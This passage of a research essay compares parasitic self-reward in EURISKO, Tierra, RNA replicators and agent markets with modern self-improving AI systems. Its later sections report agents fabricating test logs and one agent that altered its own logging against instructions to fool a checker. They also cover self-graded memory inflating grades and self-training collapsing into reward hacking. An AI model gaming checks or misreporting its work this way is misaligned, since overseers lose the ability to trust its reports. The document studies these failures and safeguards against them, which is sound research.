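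Chang and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium of such a market, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, produces the best possible overall behavior. The proof is reassuring about a single parasite at equilibrium, but it does not rule out a mutual-reward loop that needs two agents to change together. The result concerns optimal choices and does not show that evolution would lead a population to that equilibrium. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention no experiment in their summary in which parasites were present and then disappeared.

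Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own proposal addresses a different limit of the Hayek machine. Selling the entire puzzle to one agent at a time makes ownership clear, but it prevents agents from working in parallel. They suggest dividing the world into several goods, so that each agent buys only the goods it needs and changes only what it owns. Holland's rules also acted in parallel, and it was hard to decide which of them had earned a reward. Ownership of parts would address this problem, but they leave open how to work out which part of a partly hidden world belongs to whom. They do not test the design or discuss parasites.

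Baum and Durdanovic's basic algorithm adds new agents one by one and gives each an allowance, which might cause trouble. If no existing agent pays for the allowance, the money comes from outside the system, and they say outside money destroyed cooperation in their runs.

### An economy of language models

The largest recent experiment does the same and still seems to work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market of agents that share one language model and differ only in their written instructions, money and bids. Each agent has one instruction for when to offer itself and another for what to do. The agent with the highest bid acts and pays the agent that acted before it, as in the Hayek machine. Agents also pay a periodic rent, and the program deletes those that run out of money. The language model creates new agents by altering the instructions of rich agents or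 correcting those of failed ones.

The experiments covered five kinds of task. In one, the agents answered questions about companies' financial filings, and each agent could use only one of four tools. After training, the market averaged 52.5 percent across runs, compared with 45 percent for a single agent with all the tools. On a set of mathematics problems, the market averaged 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent of a single unrestricted agent, though its best run reached 57 percent.

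Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered in the financial task:

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No new agents based on successful ones | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No new agents based on failed ones | 26.0% | 40.0% |

The way the program made new agents mattered much more than the auctions did. None of these versions removed only conservation. On the mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues also tried rents ten times as high and rewards four times as high or a fifth as high, and all of these changes lowered the average. These runs do not test conservation either, because changing the size of a reward is different from letting agents create money.

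Money enters this economy in two ways that the Hayek machine prevented. Each new agent receives starting money, and the published procedure does not take it from a parent. An agent's bid is also fixed when it joins and, unlike in the Hayek machine, can exceed what the agent owns. An agent that has 3 units and bids 10 can therefore pay its predecessor 10 and end up 7 in debt.

The training procedure partly prevents this. If any agent goes bankrupt while working on a task, the program deletes it, restores the others' money to what it was before the task, and runs the task again, so the others keep nothing the bankrupt agent overspent on that task. But this doesn't stop an agent that loses money slowly. A newcomer that starts with 100 units and loses 10 on each task hands over most of its money before it goes bankrupt, and the program undoes only the last task.

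A new agent also has to bid slightly more than every agent competing with it on its first turn, so that each newcomer gets a trial. The previous agent can then sell to a buyer that still has its starting money, at a price no one has shown to be reasonable. An agent that often acted just before newcomers could get part of its income from their starting money, like the parasite described above.

One possible reason the agents kept solving problems is that the new money was small beside the rewards. The short training also seems important. The financial runs used 30 training tasks, while the Hayek machine needed a few hundred thousand problems to learn to stack 100 blocks, so selection had far less time to find a loophole in *Economy of Minds*. New agents also came from a language model used to write useful instructions, which may be less likely than random mutation to produce an agent that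 only exploits the accounts. Nobody has tested these explanations. A simple test would be to run the system for much longer, once as it is and once with parents paying for their offspring, and compare both scores and balances.

Starting money has a real benefit, which Qi and colleagues' mathematics makes clear. They show that an agent whose bids are too low for the value it provides, so that it makes a profit on average, survives forever with a probability of at least

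1 − e^(−λW)

where W is its money when it first wins and λ depends on how large and how variable its profits are. If λW is 1, the guarantee is 63 percent, and doubling the starting money raises it to 86 percent. Money that protects a useful newcomer from early bad luck can also feed a useless agent that sells to it, and the Hayek machine dealt with this by making a parent bear the risk.

They also prove that, in situations that keep recurring, bids end up close to the value of the best available agent. This guarantees useful work and rules out parasites only if the money agents pay each other comes from rewards. An agent that bids more than it earns goes broke, but in the proof its earnings include whatever the next agent pays it, even when that agent is a newcomer that overbids.

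Qi and colleagues agree with Miller and Drexler about collusion, but add that a cartel may become a monopoly if at least some part of it breaks even in its dealings with everyone else. This is a prediction, and they report no cartel in their runs.

They did check for another kind of monopoly by adding an agent with all four tools to the financial market. Its family grew briefly after about ten tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while families of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. So the kind of trial Miller and Drexler had suggested produced no monopoly here. However, the generalist was an ordinary agent with access to more tools, and it could not control its rivals' access to the auction or the tools.

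## Parasites that arise without any assigned score

Parasites can evolve even when no program keeps a score for its parts, as EURISKO did with worth, Holland's system with rule strength and the Hayek machine with money. They have also evolved among computer programs and RNA molecules that nobody rated. Unlike H59, these parasites take something real.

### Programs that run a neighbor's code

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves in a shared memory. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes runs that began with one program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor finds the markers at its own start and end, works out its length, requests a free block of that size and copies itself there. The copy then runs as a separate program. Random errors change some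 of the copies.

Ray wrote no formula for scoring programs. Each program gets a slice of processor time in turn, and once memory is about 80 percent full, a "reaper" starts deleting programs, mostly the older ones. The reaper's queue resembles a score in one respect, because a program that causes errors moves closer to deletion. But a program can't directly change its position in the queue, and the first parasite didn't need to.

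That parasite has 45 instructions and can arise from an error in a single bit. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program. If the error changes 1100 to 1110, the program treats the start of the copying code as its own end. It then calculates its length as 45 and produces a daughter with no copying code.

The daughter can't reproduce alone, but when it calls for copying code, Tierra searches nearby memory for a matching marker, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. Programs in Tierra can read and run the code in one another's memory, though they can't write there. If an ancestor is close enough, the daughter runs the ancestor's copying code on its own processor time and makes a copy of itself. The ancestor loses nothing directly, but it now competes for memory with a program that has little more than half as much code to copy. Such parasites typically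 appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

The parasites needed no score, but they benefited from Ray's rule for sharing processor time. He studied them most closely in runs that favored small programs. Equal time slices have this effect because a shorter program finishes copying sooner. Ray could cancel the advantage by giving each program time in proportion to its length.

The supply of hosts also limited the parasites. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach, so their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

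### Defenses and further parasites

Some hosts evolved resistance. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two hosts of one 79-instruction type, it reproduced for a while and then died out, but it survived indefinitely with ancestors as hosts. A description in the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica explains such immunity. A program normally keeps a record of its own location and length while it copies itself. The immune host's code fails to preserve this record, so a parasite that runs the code loses the record of what to copy. The host avoids this problem by measuring itself again before each copy, which takes extra time.

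Parasites that also remeasured themselves could get around this defense. Ray found a 51-instruction parasite that could live alongside the immune hosts. Seven new instructions had replaced one of its old ones. He tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could live alongside these hosts.

Other hosts exploited the parasites. One such "hyper-parasite" has 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of location and length with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. This is the closest thing in Tierra to H59's forgery, since one program gains by changing another's record. But the record determines what a processor copies, so changing it produces copies directly rather than through a rating.

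Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some evolved into a 61-instruction form that could reproduce only next to others like it, because it relied on neighbors passing control back and forth. Then 27-instruction programs invaded these groups by sitting between two neighbors and capturing control as it passed.

Parasites also had benefits. Ray started one run with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 remained, counting the parasite. *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016) reports a similar benefit in a simulation of RNA-like molecules spread over space, where strong parasites indirectly improved the evolution of copying. Neither result concerns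 rules that falsify a rating.

### Starting from random programs

Ray wrote the ancestor by hand, which leaves open whether self-copying programs need a designer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. Although the system had no goal or score, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

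In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced in detail, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355 but could not tolerate zeros in the memory. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of replicators took over. The zeros may have been only debris rather than parasites, so the experiment is much better evidence that replicators can arise without a score than that parasites can.

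It also shows that the speed of a takeover depends on which programs can meet. The time a replicator needed to fill half the memory grew with the logarithm of the number of programs when any two could meet, but with the square root on a square grid where only near neighbors could meet. If replicators double every epoch, making the population four times as large adds about two epochs when any two programs can meet, but doubles the time on the grid. Different replicators could also coexist and compete on the grid.

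### Short RNA and a borrowed enzyme

Some viruses store their genes in RNA, a chain molecule. One of them, Qβ, infects bacteria and has an enzyme that copies its RNA. *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites* (Matsumura, Kun and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1967 experiment in which Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman used this enzyme to copy the virus's RNA in the laboratory. Selection for fast copying led to the loss of 83 percent of the genome.

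Short molecules have an advantage because they take less time to copy. The review *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* explains that most mutations in an RNA that helps copy others would destroy that ability but leave the molecule able to be copied itself. The mutant can then lose the parts it no longer uses, which makes it faster to copy.

Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, used a host RNA about 2,000 units long that carries the instructions for the main part of the enzyme that copies it. A mixture of bacterial components makes the enzyme from these instructions. Parasitic RNAs about 220 units long appeared without anyone adding them. They lacked the instructions for the enzyme, but it copied them too.

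The experiment ran for 19 rounds of five hours, and in each round the experimenters diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh ingredients. In an ordinary test tube, the parasites soon outnumbered the hosts about a hundred to one. The few remaining hosts produced too little new enzyme for either kind of RNA to keep multiplying. Five rounds of dilution reduce an RNA that has stopped multiplying to about a three-thousandth of its amount. Both kinds became undetectable and did not reappear in another five rounds.

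Bansho and colleagues also divided the same mixture into water droplets in oil, about two thousandths of a millimeter across. Here both RNAs declined and then recovered, and their numbers rose and fell much as in Tierra. Droplets helped in two ways. They kept newly made enzyme close to the host that had produced it, and they gave some hosts a place without parasites. When there was on average one parasite for every four droplets, a host had a chance of

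e^(−0.25) = 0.78

of being in a droplet with none. There it could multiply before the next mixing.

After 24 more rounds, the host had evolved an enzyme that copied the parasite much less readily. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) continued the experiment to 120 rounds in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*. In a direct contest, an early parasite multiplied about 200-fold while the original host did not double. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold against the same parasite. By then, new parasites about 500 and 1,000 units long had appeared. These results come from a single long run, so we don't know how often hosts and parasites would evolve this way.

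### When the enzyme comes from outside

Matsumura and colleagues supplied the copying enzyme themselves, an important change for the comparison with EURISKO. Their long RNA instead cut a test molecule, making it glow orange. Short RNAs that did no cutting could therefore keep multiplying after the long RNA was gone.

The researchers compared three arrangements, running each twice. In an undivided mixture, the useful RNA was gone by round 4. When they divided the mixture into about a million droplets and pooled them all after each round, it lasted only until about round 7. In the third arrangement, they kept only the droplets that glowed orange and pooled the RNA from those. The useful RNA was still there at round 9, and more than 86 percent of the droplets with copied RNA were performing the useful RNA's function.

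Sorting could even reverse a takeover by parasites. One mixture began with four parasites for every useful RNA, and the parasites copied 1.46 times as fast as the useful RNA. By the third round, 92 percent of the mixture was useful RNA.

Sorting left a much larger share of useful RNA when droplets started with fewer molecules. Useful RNA made up 83 percent of the total after sorting when droplets started with an average of 0.6 molecules, and 28 percent when they started with an average of 6.9. If molecules enter droplets at random, 73 percent of occupied droplets start with a single molecule at the lower average, and fewer than 1 percent do at the higher one. A parasite does no useful work, so sorting removes it when it is alone in a droplet, but it can survive if it shares the droplet with a useful RNA that does the work.

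Sorting also favored slower parasites. In the model that Matsumura and colleagues fitted to their results, the most successful parasite in an undivided mixture copied itself 1.6 times as fast as the useful RNA. With sorting, the most common parasite was only 1.18 times as fast. Faster parasites left too little useful RNA in their droplets, so those droplets did not glow enough to be kept.

### Taking a service and falsifying a score

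The parasites differ most in what happens to them when nothing useful remains.

| Parasite | What it takes | What happens when useful members are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra's 45-instruction program | use of a neighbor's copying code | it can't reproduce, and dies out |
| Short RNA, with an enzyme that the host encodes | use of the enzyme | enzyme production stops, and dilution removes it |
| Short RNA, with an enzyme from outside | use of the enzyme | it continues to multiply |
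| Rule that forges authorship | credit for other rules' finds | it gets no new credit, but keeps any worth it has not lost |
| Rules in a mutual-reward loop | worth that they create | they continue to gain worth, up to any ceiling |

The first two parasites need a living host, because only the host can provide the service. A shortage of hosts hurts the parasites more than it hurts the hosts, so the hosts can recover. The short RNA in Matsumura and colleagues' undivided mixture is more like a self-rewarding rule, because the experimenters supplied enzyme whether or not any useful RNA was left, just as a computer supplies processing time whether or not a program discovers anything. Even this RNA differs from such a rule, though, because it succeeds by actually being copied faster, not by falsifying anything.

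A forger like H59 depends on other rules for finds to sign. But as in the authorship model, a shortage of finds hurts honest rules just as much, so they gain no chance to recover. H59 also had a stored worth of 999, which would still have given it a claim on processing time after all discoveries had stopped, unless the program lowered it. Such a rule might therefore meet no limit until a person notices that the system is no longer producing useful work.

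Hosts also have a defense against parasites. They provide the copying code or enzyme that parasites need, and a mutation can make it less useful to parasites. A heuristic that made a discovery in EURISKO had no such defense, because the system's records determined which heuristic received credit.

### Would separate groups protect heuristics?

Droplets alone do not fully protect against parasites, as the unsorted droplets show. More recently, AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reported a droplet experiment in a flow reactor in which RNA lost its diversity and often died out, although earlier droplet experiments had kept RNA replicating for more than 240 generations. Too much mixing undoes the separation between droplets by carrying parasites into groups that were free of them.

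None of these experiments used heuristics, and the accounts of EURISKO by Lenat and by Miller and Drexler report no controlled test of separate groups. Lenat did something loosely similar when he sorted versions of EURISKO by hand, giving more processors to those he found promising. But he also removed individual rules, so it is impossible to tell how much the sorting contributed.

A proper test would run many copies of a program separately, keep the most productive, and occasionally exchange rules between them. Productivity would have to be measured by independently checked finds, which would remove forgers. Sorting by total worth would not remove them, because forgers can cut a program's finds without lowering its total worth. Matsumura and colleagues faced the same choice. They also used a green dye to measure how much RNA a droplet contained, and sorting by that alone would have kept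 droplets full of parasites.

Group size would be a harder problem. A single RNA molecule can do its job alone in a droplet, but a discovery like AM's needs dozens of heuristics, so groups of heuristics would have to be fairly large. *The generality of transient compartmentalization and its associated error thresholds* (2019) explains that large groups of molecules differ too little for selection among them to work, while very small groups often lose their useful members by chance. If one rule in a hundred is a forger, about 60 percent of random groups of 50 rules contain no forgers, but if one in ten is, only about 0.5 percent do. Separation into groups would therefore have to begin while forgers were still rare.

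## Self-reward in AI systems that revise themselves today

Many AI systems now revise their own code, notes or training, and most of them keep some record of what has worked. Three tests help show how close such a system comes to the conditions that produced H59. A system meets the persistence test if it keeps or copies some unit, such as a rule, a program or a written lesson. It meets the selection test if a recorded value determines which units it keeps, copies or uses. It meets the false-credit test if a unit's value can rise through anything other than useful work.

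EURISKO met all three in the case of H59. The false-credit test covers both self-reward, where a unit misleads its judge, and cases where the judge overrates a unit that did nothing to cause the mistake.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent changes this code, but the model stays fixed.

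The system keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks one as a parent. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to become parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in public software projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent.

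The agents cannot change the code that maintains the archive and picks parents, so the system has a protected evaluator in roughly Lenat's sense. The gains also seem to be real. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, the best agent solved 59.5 percent of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent with the same model. On a different benchmark, not used in its evolution, the best agent solved 28.9 percent of tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the first agent. An agent that had only learned to exploit flaws in one test would probably not have improved this much on another.

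In a side experiment, the agents sometimes wrote out the commands and results of a test run that had never happened. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, reports that such a fake log then became part of the agent's context, and that the agent later believed its changes had been tested. The fake log should not have raised the agent's benchmark score, since that depended on tests the benchmark supplied.

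Jenny Zhang and colleagues then ran the system to cure this fault. A checker searched the agents' logs from three programming tasks for signs of the fault and gave each agent a score of up to 2. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it still had the fault. It had altered its own logging, against instructions, so that the checker no longer detected the fault.

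This case meets all three tests because the archive kept the agent, the score affected its chance of having offspring, and the score rose without useful work. If the run had continued, selection would have favored this agent over the honest one as a parent, as long as both had the same number of children. The short route to the perfect score also fits Miller and Drexler's argument that an easily rewarded rule overtakes rules that must do the work.

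The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Jenny Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code. Hiding it helped but was not enough, because the check still relied on evidence that the agents produced. Sakana AI says the cheating was easy to find because the archive records every change. That is an advantage over the case of H59, which Lenat's group could explain only after watching it run.

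*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure for modifying agents, much as EURISKO treated rules about rules as ordinary rules. But *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on the same system, describes a fixed rule for choosing parents and set procedures for scoring them. An agent can therefore change how it produces its children but not how the system rates them.

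Changes to the selection rule can also change how much an agent gains by cheating. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This should help an agent whose own score is modest but whose offspring do well. It could also favor a cheating trick that passes from parent to child, since each descendant that used it would raise the whole clade's rating.

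### Stores of written lessons

In other systems, the code stays fixed, and a language model writes lessons to a file after finishing a task and reads them before starting the next. Such a file resembles EURISKO's collection of heuristics more closely than an archive of whole agents does, because many small rules of thumb operate within the same program.

ACE, the system described in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), records with each lesson how often it has been marked helpful and how often it has been marked harmful. The Generator attempts the task and points out which lessons were useful or misleading, the Reflector draws new lessons from the attempt, and the Curator adds them to the file. In the main experiments, one language model played all three roles, so the model that wrote the lessons also judged them.

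ACE works well when it gets reliable feedback from its environment. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, it raised the average score from 42.4 to 57.2 percent without access to correct answers, because the model could see whether its code ran. When the system learned as it answered financial questions, also without access to correct answers, its accuracy rose from 67.5 to 78.5 percent on one set but fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent on another. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the file when feedback is unreliable.

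Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, found a lesson that had gained value it didn't deserve. The lesson was to always give a non-empty answer when finishing a task, but many AppWorld tasks expect no answer. With rules like this one in its instructions, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0 percent of such tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without them. The model had marked the lesson helpful 123 times and never harmful, although the lesson belonged to the group that reduced success most.

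The lesson received its marks because it applied to the last step of every task. The model detected that the agent had followed a sensible-looking rule, but it had no attempt without the rule for comparison. Holland's "going home" rule could collect rewards in a similar way. When Pham and colleagues told the model which individual tests had failed, it wrote no such rule.

The false marks had little effect in ACE itself. Pham and colleagues note that ACE never removes a lesson for a bad record and always shows the agent the whole file, so a lesson with 123 marks is no more likely to survive than one with none. ACE therefore meets the selection test only weakly. To see what would happen if the marks mattered more, Pham and colleagues cut each harmful file to 40 percent of its length, keeping the lessons with the best marks. Three of the four shortened files still did harm.

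A bad file can do a lot of damage. In one run, the agent scored 69.6 points lower with its file than without one. Chance also had a large effect. In one setting, the agent scored 78.4 without a file, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three files built from the same tasks in different orders.

Even an accurate count of a lesson's successes can mislead if the lesson does harm elsewhere. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons helped on tasks like the one that had prompted them but hurt on tasks that looked similar and did not call for them. Lessons also have to share the model's attention. *Hippo* (2026) reports that a store that keeps adding experience without merging or pruning can lose its early gains and end up worse than no memory. A useless lesson can therefore be a parasite even if nobody rates it.

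Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that Pham and colleagues also tested, is closer to EURISKO in that the same model can change both a lesson and its count of successful uses, much as worth was an editable slot in a EURISKO unit. After each batch of tasks, one model call rewrites the whole file, including the counts. The model decides which attempts succeeded without seeing the true result. Pham and colleagues found that these files were also unstable, since one run scored 13.2 points higher than with no file and another scored 14.0 lower on the same benchmark, but they report no entry that raised its own count.

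### Measuring a lesson by leaving it out

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy that ignores the marks. They sort the lessons into eight groups and include or leave out each group at random on every practice task. The estimated effect of a group is

(average success with the group) − (average success without it)

Because the agent sees a random selection of groups, the effects of the other groups should average out. The system then keeps only groups with a positive effect and checks the result on new practice tasks, with the option of using no file. Across the experiments, the average score was 66.9 with this method, 55.5 with the whole file and 54.1 with no file. When the model chose the lessons itself, the average was 53.8, slightly worse than with no file.

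They test groups because one lesson seldom has a measurable effect. The variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/n, where n is the number of practice attempts and σ² is the variance of scores on a given task. For pass-or-fail tasks, σ² is at most 0.25, so 400 attempts could leave a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point could take 10,000 attempts.

The same method could have exposed H59. If Lenat had switched heuristics off at random, the number of good conjectures would not have fallen when H59 was off, no matter how many had carried its name. This would have required many runs on slow machines and a person, rather than the rules, to judge which conjectures were good, but nobody would have needed to understand what H59 did.

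### Stored attempts with inflated grades

Some systems store whole attempts, each with a grade, instead of lessons. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found that when a language model graded its own attempts, it gave wrong ones grades that were too high. The agent tended to rely most on the wrong attempts it had overrated most.

Suppose a system chooses each attempt with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the attempt's grade and a smaller T makes grades matter more. The store holds 80 correct attempts with a grade of 1 and 20 wrong ones, and T is 0.5. If the wrong attempts have an honest grade of 0, the system chooses one of them about 3 percent of the time. If their grade is 0.8, it chooses one about 14 percent of the time.

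Choosing attempts only by their similarity to the new task does not fully solve this. If the agent still sees the grades, a high grade may make it more likely to imitate a wrong attempt. It may then give the new attempt a high grade and store that too. Such a mistake is the closest thing to a replicator in these stores, because it can lead to altered copies of itself and its grade affects how many there are.

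On BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries, an agent with self-graded memory still did slightly better than one without memory, at 54.0 percent against 52.4 percent. A correction that lowered suspicious grades without using the true answers raised accuracy to 56.9 percent. Memory with inflated grades therefore gave less than half the benefit of memory with corrected grades.

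Using a different judge may not help. Asadolahi and colleagues found that stronger models, models from other developers and panels of judges tended to make mistakes related to the first judge's. They argue that any errors in a corrective signal must be independent of the first judge's bias, as they are when a program runs the query or looks up a fact. This adds a condition to Lenat's remedy, since a protected evaluator with the same blind spots as the system it judges will not correct the mistakes they cause.

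### Models trained on their own verdicts

A model can also use its judgments to change its own weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example, a model scored its own answers and then trained on the results. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied a simpler version for mathematics and ran it until it failed.

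For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions. The training program treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to each solution that reached it and 0 to the others. It then trained the model to make rewarded solutions more likely. If 14 solutions agreed on a wrong answer and 12 reached the right one, the program would reward the 14 wrong solutions.

At first this worked surprisingly well, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. It did about as well as training with true answers on two of the three training sets, and on DAPO, the third and hardest, it reached about 75 percent of what training with true answers finally achieved.

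On DAPO, accuracy on new problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. At 16 problems a step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or about half of the set. The model's outputs also moved sharply away from those of the original model. After the collapse, it wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. Such a model gets the highest possible reward because all of its solutions agree.

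| Training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|
| all of DAPO (17,398 problems) | accuracy peaks at about 400 to 600 steps, then collapses |
| the easiest third of DAPO | no collapse in three passes |
| MATH (12,000 problems) | collapse after more than two passes |
| the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest | quick leveling off, no collapse |

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on hard problems, a model learns to give consistent answers more easily than it learns to solve the problems. The result for the easiest third of DAPO supports this, since three passes would take about 1,090 steps at the usual rate, well past the point where training on the full set went wrong. On the 30 contest problems, the model soon settled on one answer to each, which left little more to reward.

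The simplest safeguard was to stop training in time. Holding out 1 percent of DAPO, with true answers, was enough to show when accuracy had peaked. Another safeguard was to collect the original model's most common answers once and use them as labels throughout training. This amounts to a protected evaluator, since training could no longer affect the labels. It kept training stable and worked about as well as the changing labels did at their best, so updating the labels added little in this case. Iacob and colleagues had more success with changing judges, but they held them to a fixed standard.

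Collapse is still a research problem, and *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) is about training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself.

### Program search with an outside evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids most of these problems by keeping the evaluator, the code that scores programs, outside the code that evolves. A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system scores and ranks the new versions and returns only the highest-ranked correct ones to the database.

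Some of these programs do the same job as EURISKO's heuristics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes runs in which AlphaEvolve evolved methods for finding mathematical constructions. The evaluator gave each method a fixed amount of time and scored the best construction the method found. H59 would have scored badly, because it found nothing itself, and adding its name to another program's construction would not have affected the score. Useless code can still survive inside a good program, since the system copies the whole program, but it has no score of its own to raise.

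A program in AlphaEvolve can therefore get false credit mainly through a gap in the evaluator. Closing such gaps can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This suggests that their first evaluators often rewarded results they did not want. That would be ordinary exploitation of a badly stated goal, as no program changed its own score.

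*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) identifies the main limitation of this approach, which is that it works only in fields where someone can write a reliable evaluator. This is often possible for algorithms and proofs. EURISKO also tried to judge which new concepts and conjectures were interesting, for which there was no outside test. AlphaEvolve avoids the kind of self-reward seen in H59 partly because it leaves such judgments to people.

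### A script that relaunched itself

Johnson's account of a EURISKO heuristic that kept triggering itself has a modern counterpart in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior in AI systems. One account involves the system presented in *The AI Scientist* (2024), which automates research and reviews its own results. The system wrote a script that called itself over and over and then crashed.

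Like that heuristic, the script was a parasite that took computing resources without needing a rating. The case is evidence that systems that write their own code still produce runaway loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts a strict time limit on each run, which would stop a script like this one but not stop an agent from misleading a checker.

### How far the likeness to H59 goes

| System | Unit that persists | Does a recorded value decide its future? | Can the value rise without useful work? |
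|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a coding agent | yes, it affects the chance of offspring | yes, in one case by misleading a checker |
| ACE | a written lesson | hardly, since every lesson stays in use | yes, by applying to every task |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | an entry in a rewritten file | possibly, since the model sees the count when rewriting | yes, if the model misjudges its own success |
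| Self-graded memory | a stored attempt | yes, through choice or trust | yes, by looking correct |
| Training on majority answers | a tendency in one model's weights | yes, but rewards act on the whole model | yes, through agreement |
| AlphaEvolve | a program | yes, it decides which programs return to the database | mainly through a gap in the evaluator |
| AI Scientist script | a running script | no | it has no such value |

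The agent that fooled the checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine most resembles H59. Both changed a record used to judge them, and neither had to overwrite its own rating. However, H59 took credit for other rules' discoveries, while the agent concealed a fault of its own. The agents also had no access to the scores or the selection code, so a person could have stopped the trick by repairing the checker and scoring the archive again. In EURISKO, the rules could have edited the repair. Exploiting an outside test is therefore a more limited fault than controlling the record of one's own worth, though it can do as much damage until someone notices.

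ACE's overrated lesson got credit for successes it had not caused, much as a rule does when it forges authorship. But the lesson was only text, and a separate step in the program made the mistake. A lesson could reward itself if its wording led the model to mark it helpful. This seems possible because the model reads the lessons it marks, but neither Qizheng Zhang and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues describe such a case.

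The comparison is weakest for models trained on their own verdicts. A single model has no separate rules that compete for processing time, and each training step can change all of its behavior at once. Its 32 solutions resemble a mutual-reward loop, since each is rewarded when others agree with it, without needing any outside success. But they all come from the same model and disappear after the training step. Only the changed model remains, so its collapse is a failure of the whole system rather than a takeover by one part.

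Fairly small changes could bring some of these systems closer to EURISKO. ACE would fully meet the selection test if it deleted lessons with poor marks, which is an obvious way to save space. Jenny Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents might modify the process that chooses parents and distributes computing time. The agents would then influence the same kind of decision that worth governed in EURISKO. They also suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to the remedy Lenat adopted after H59.
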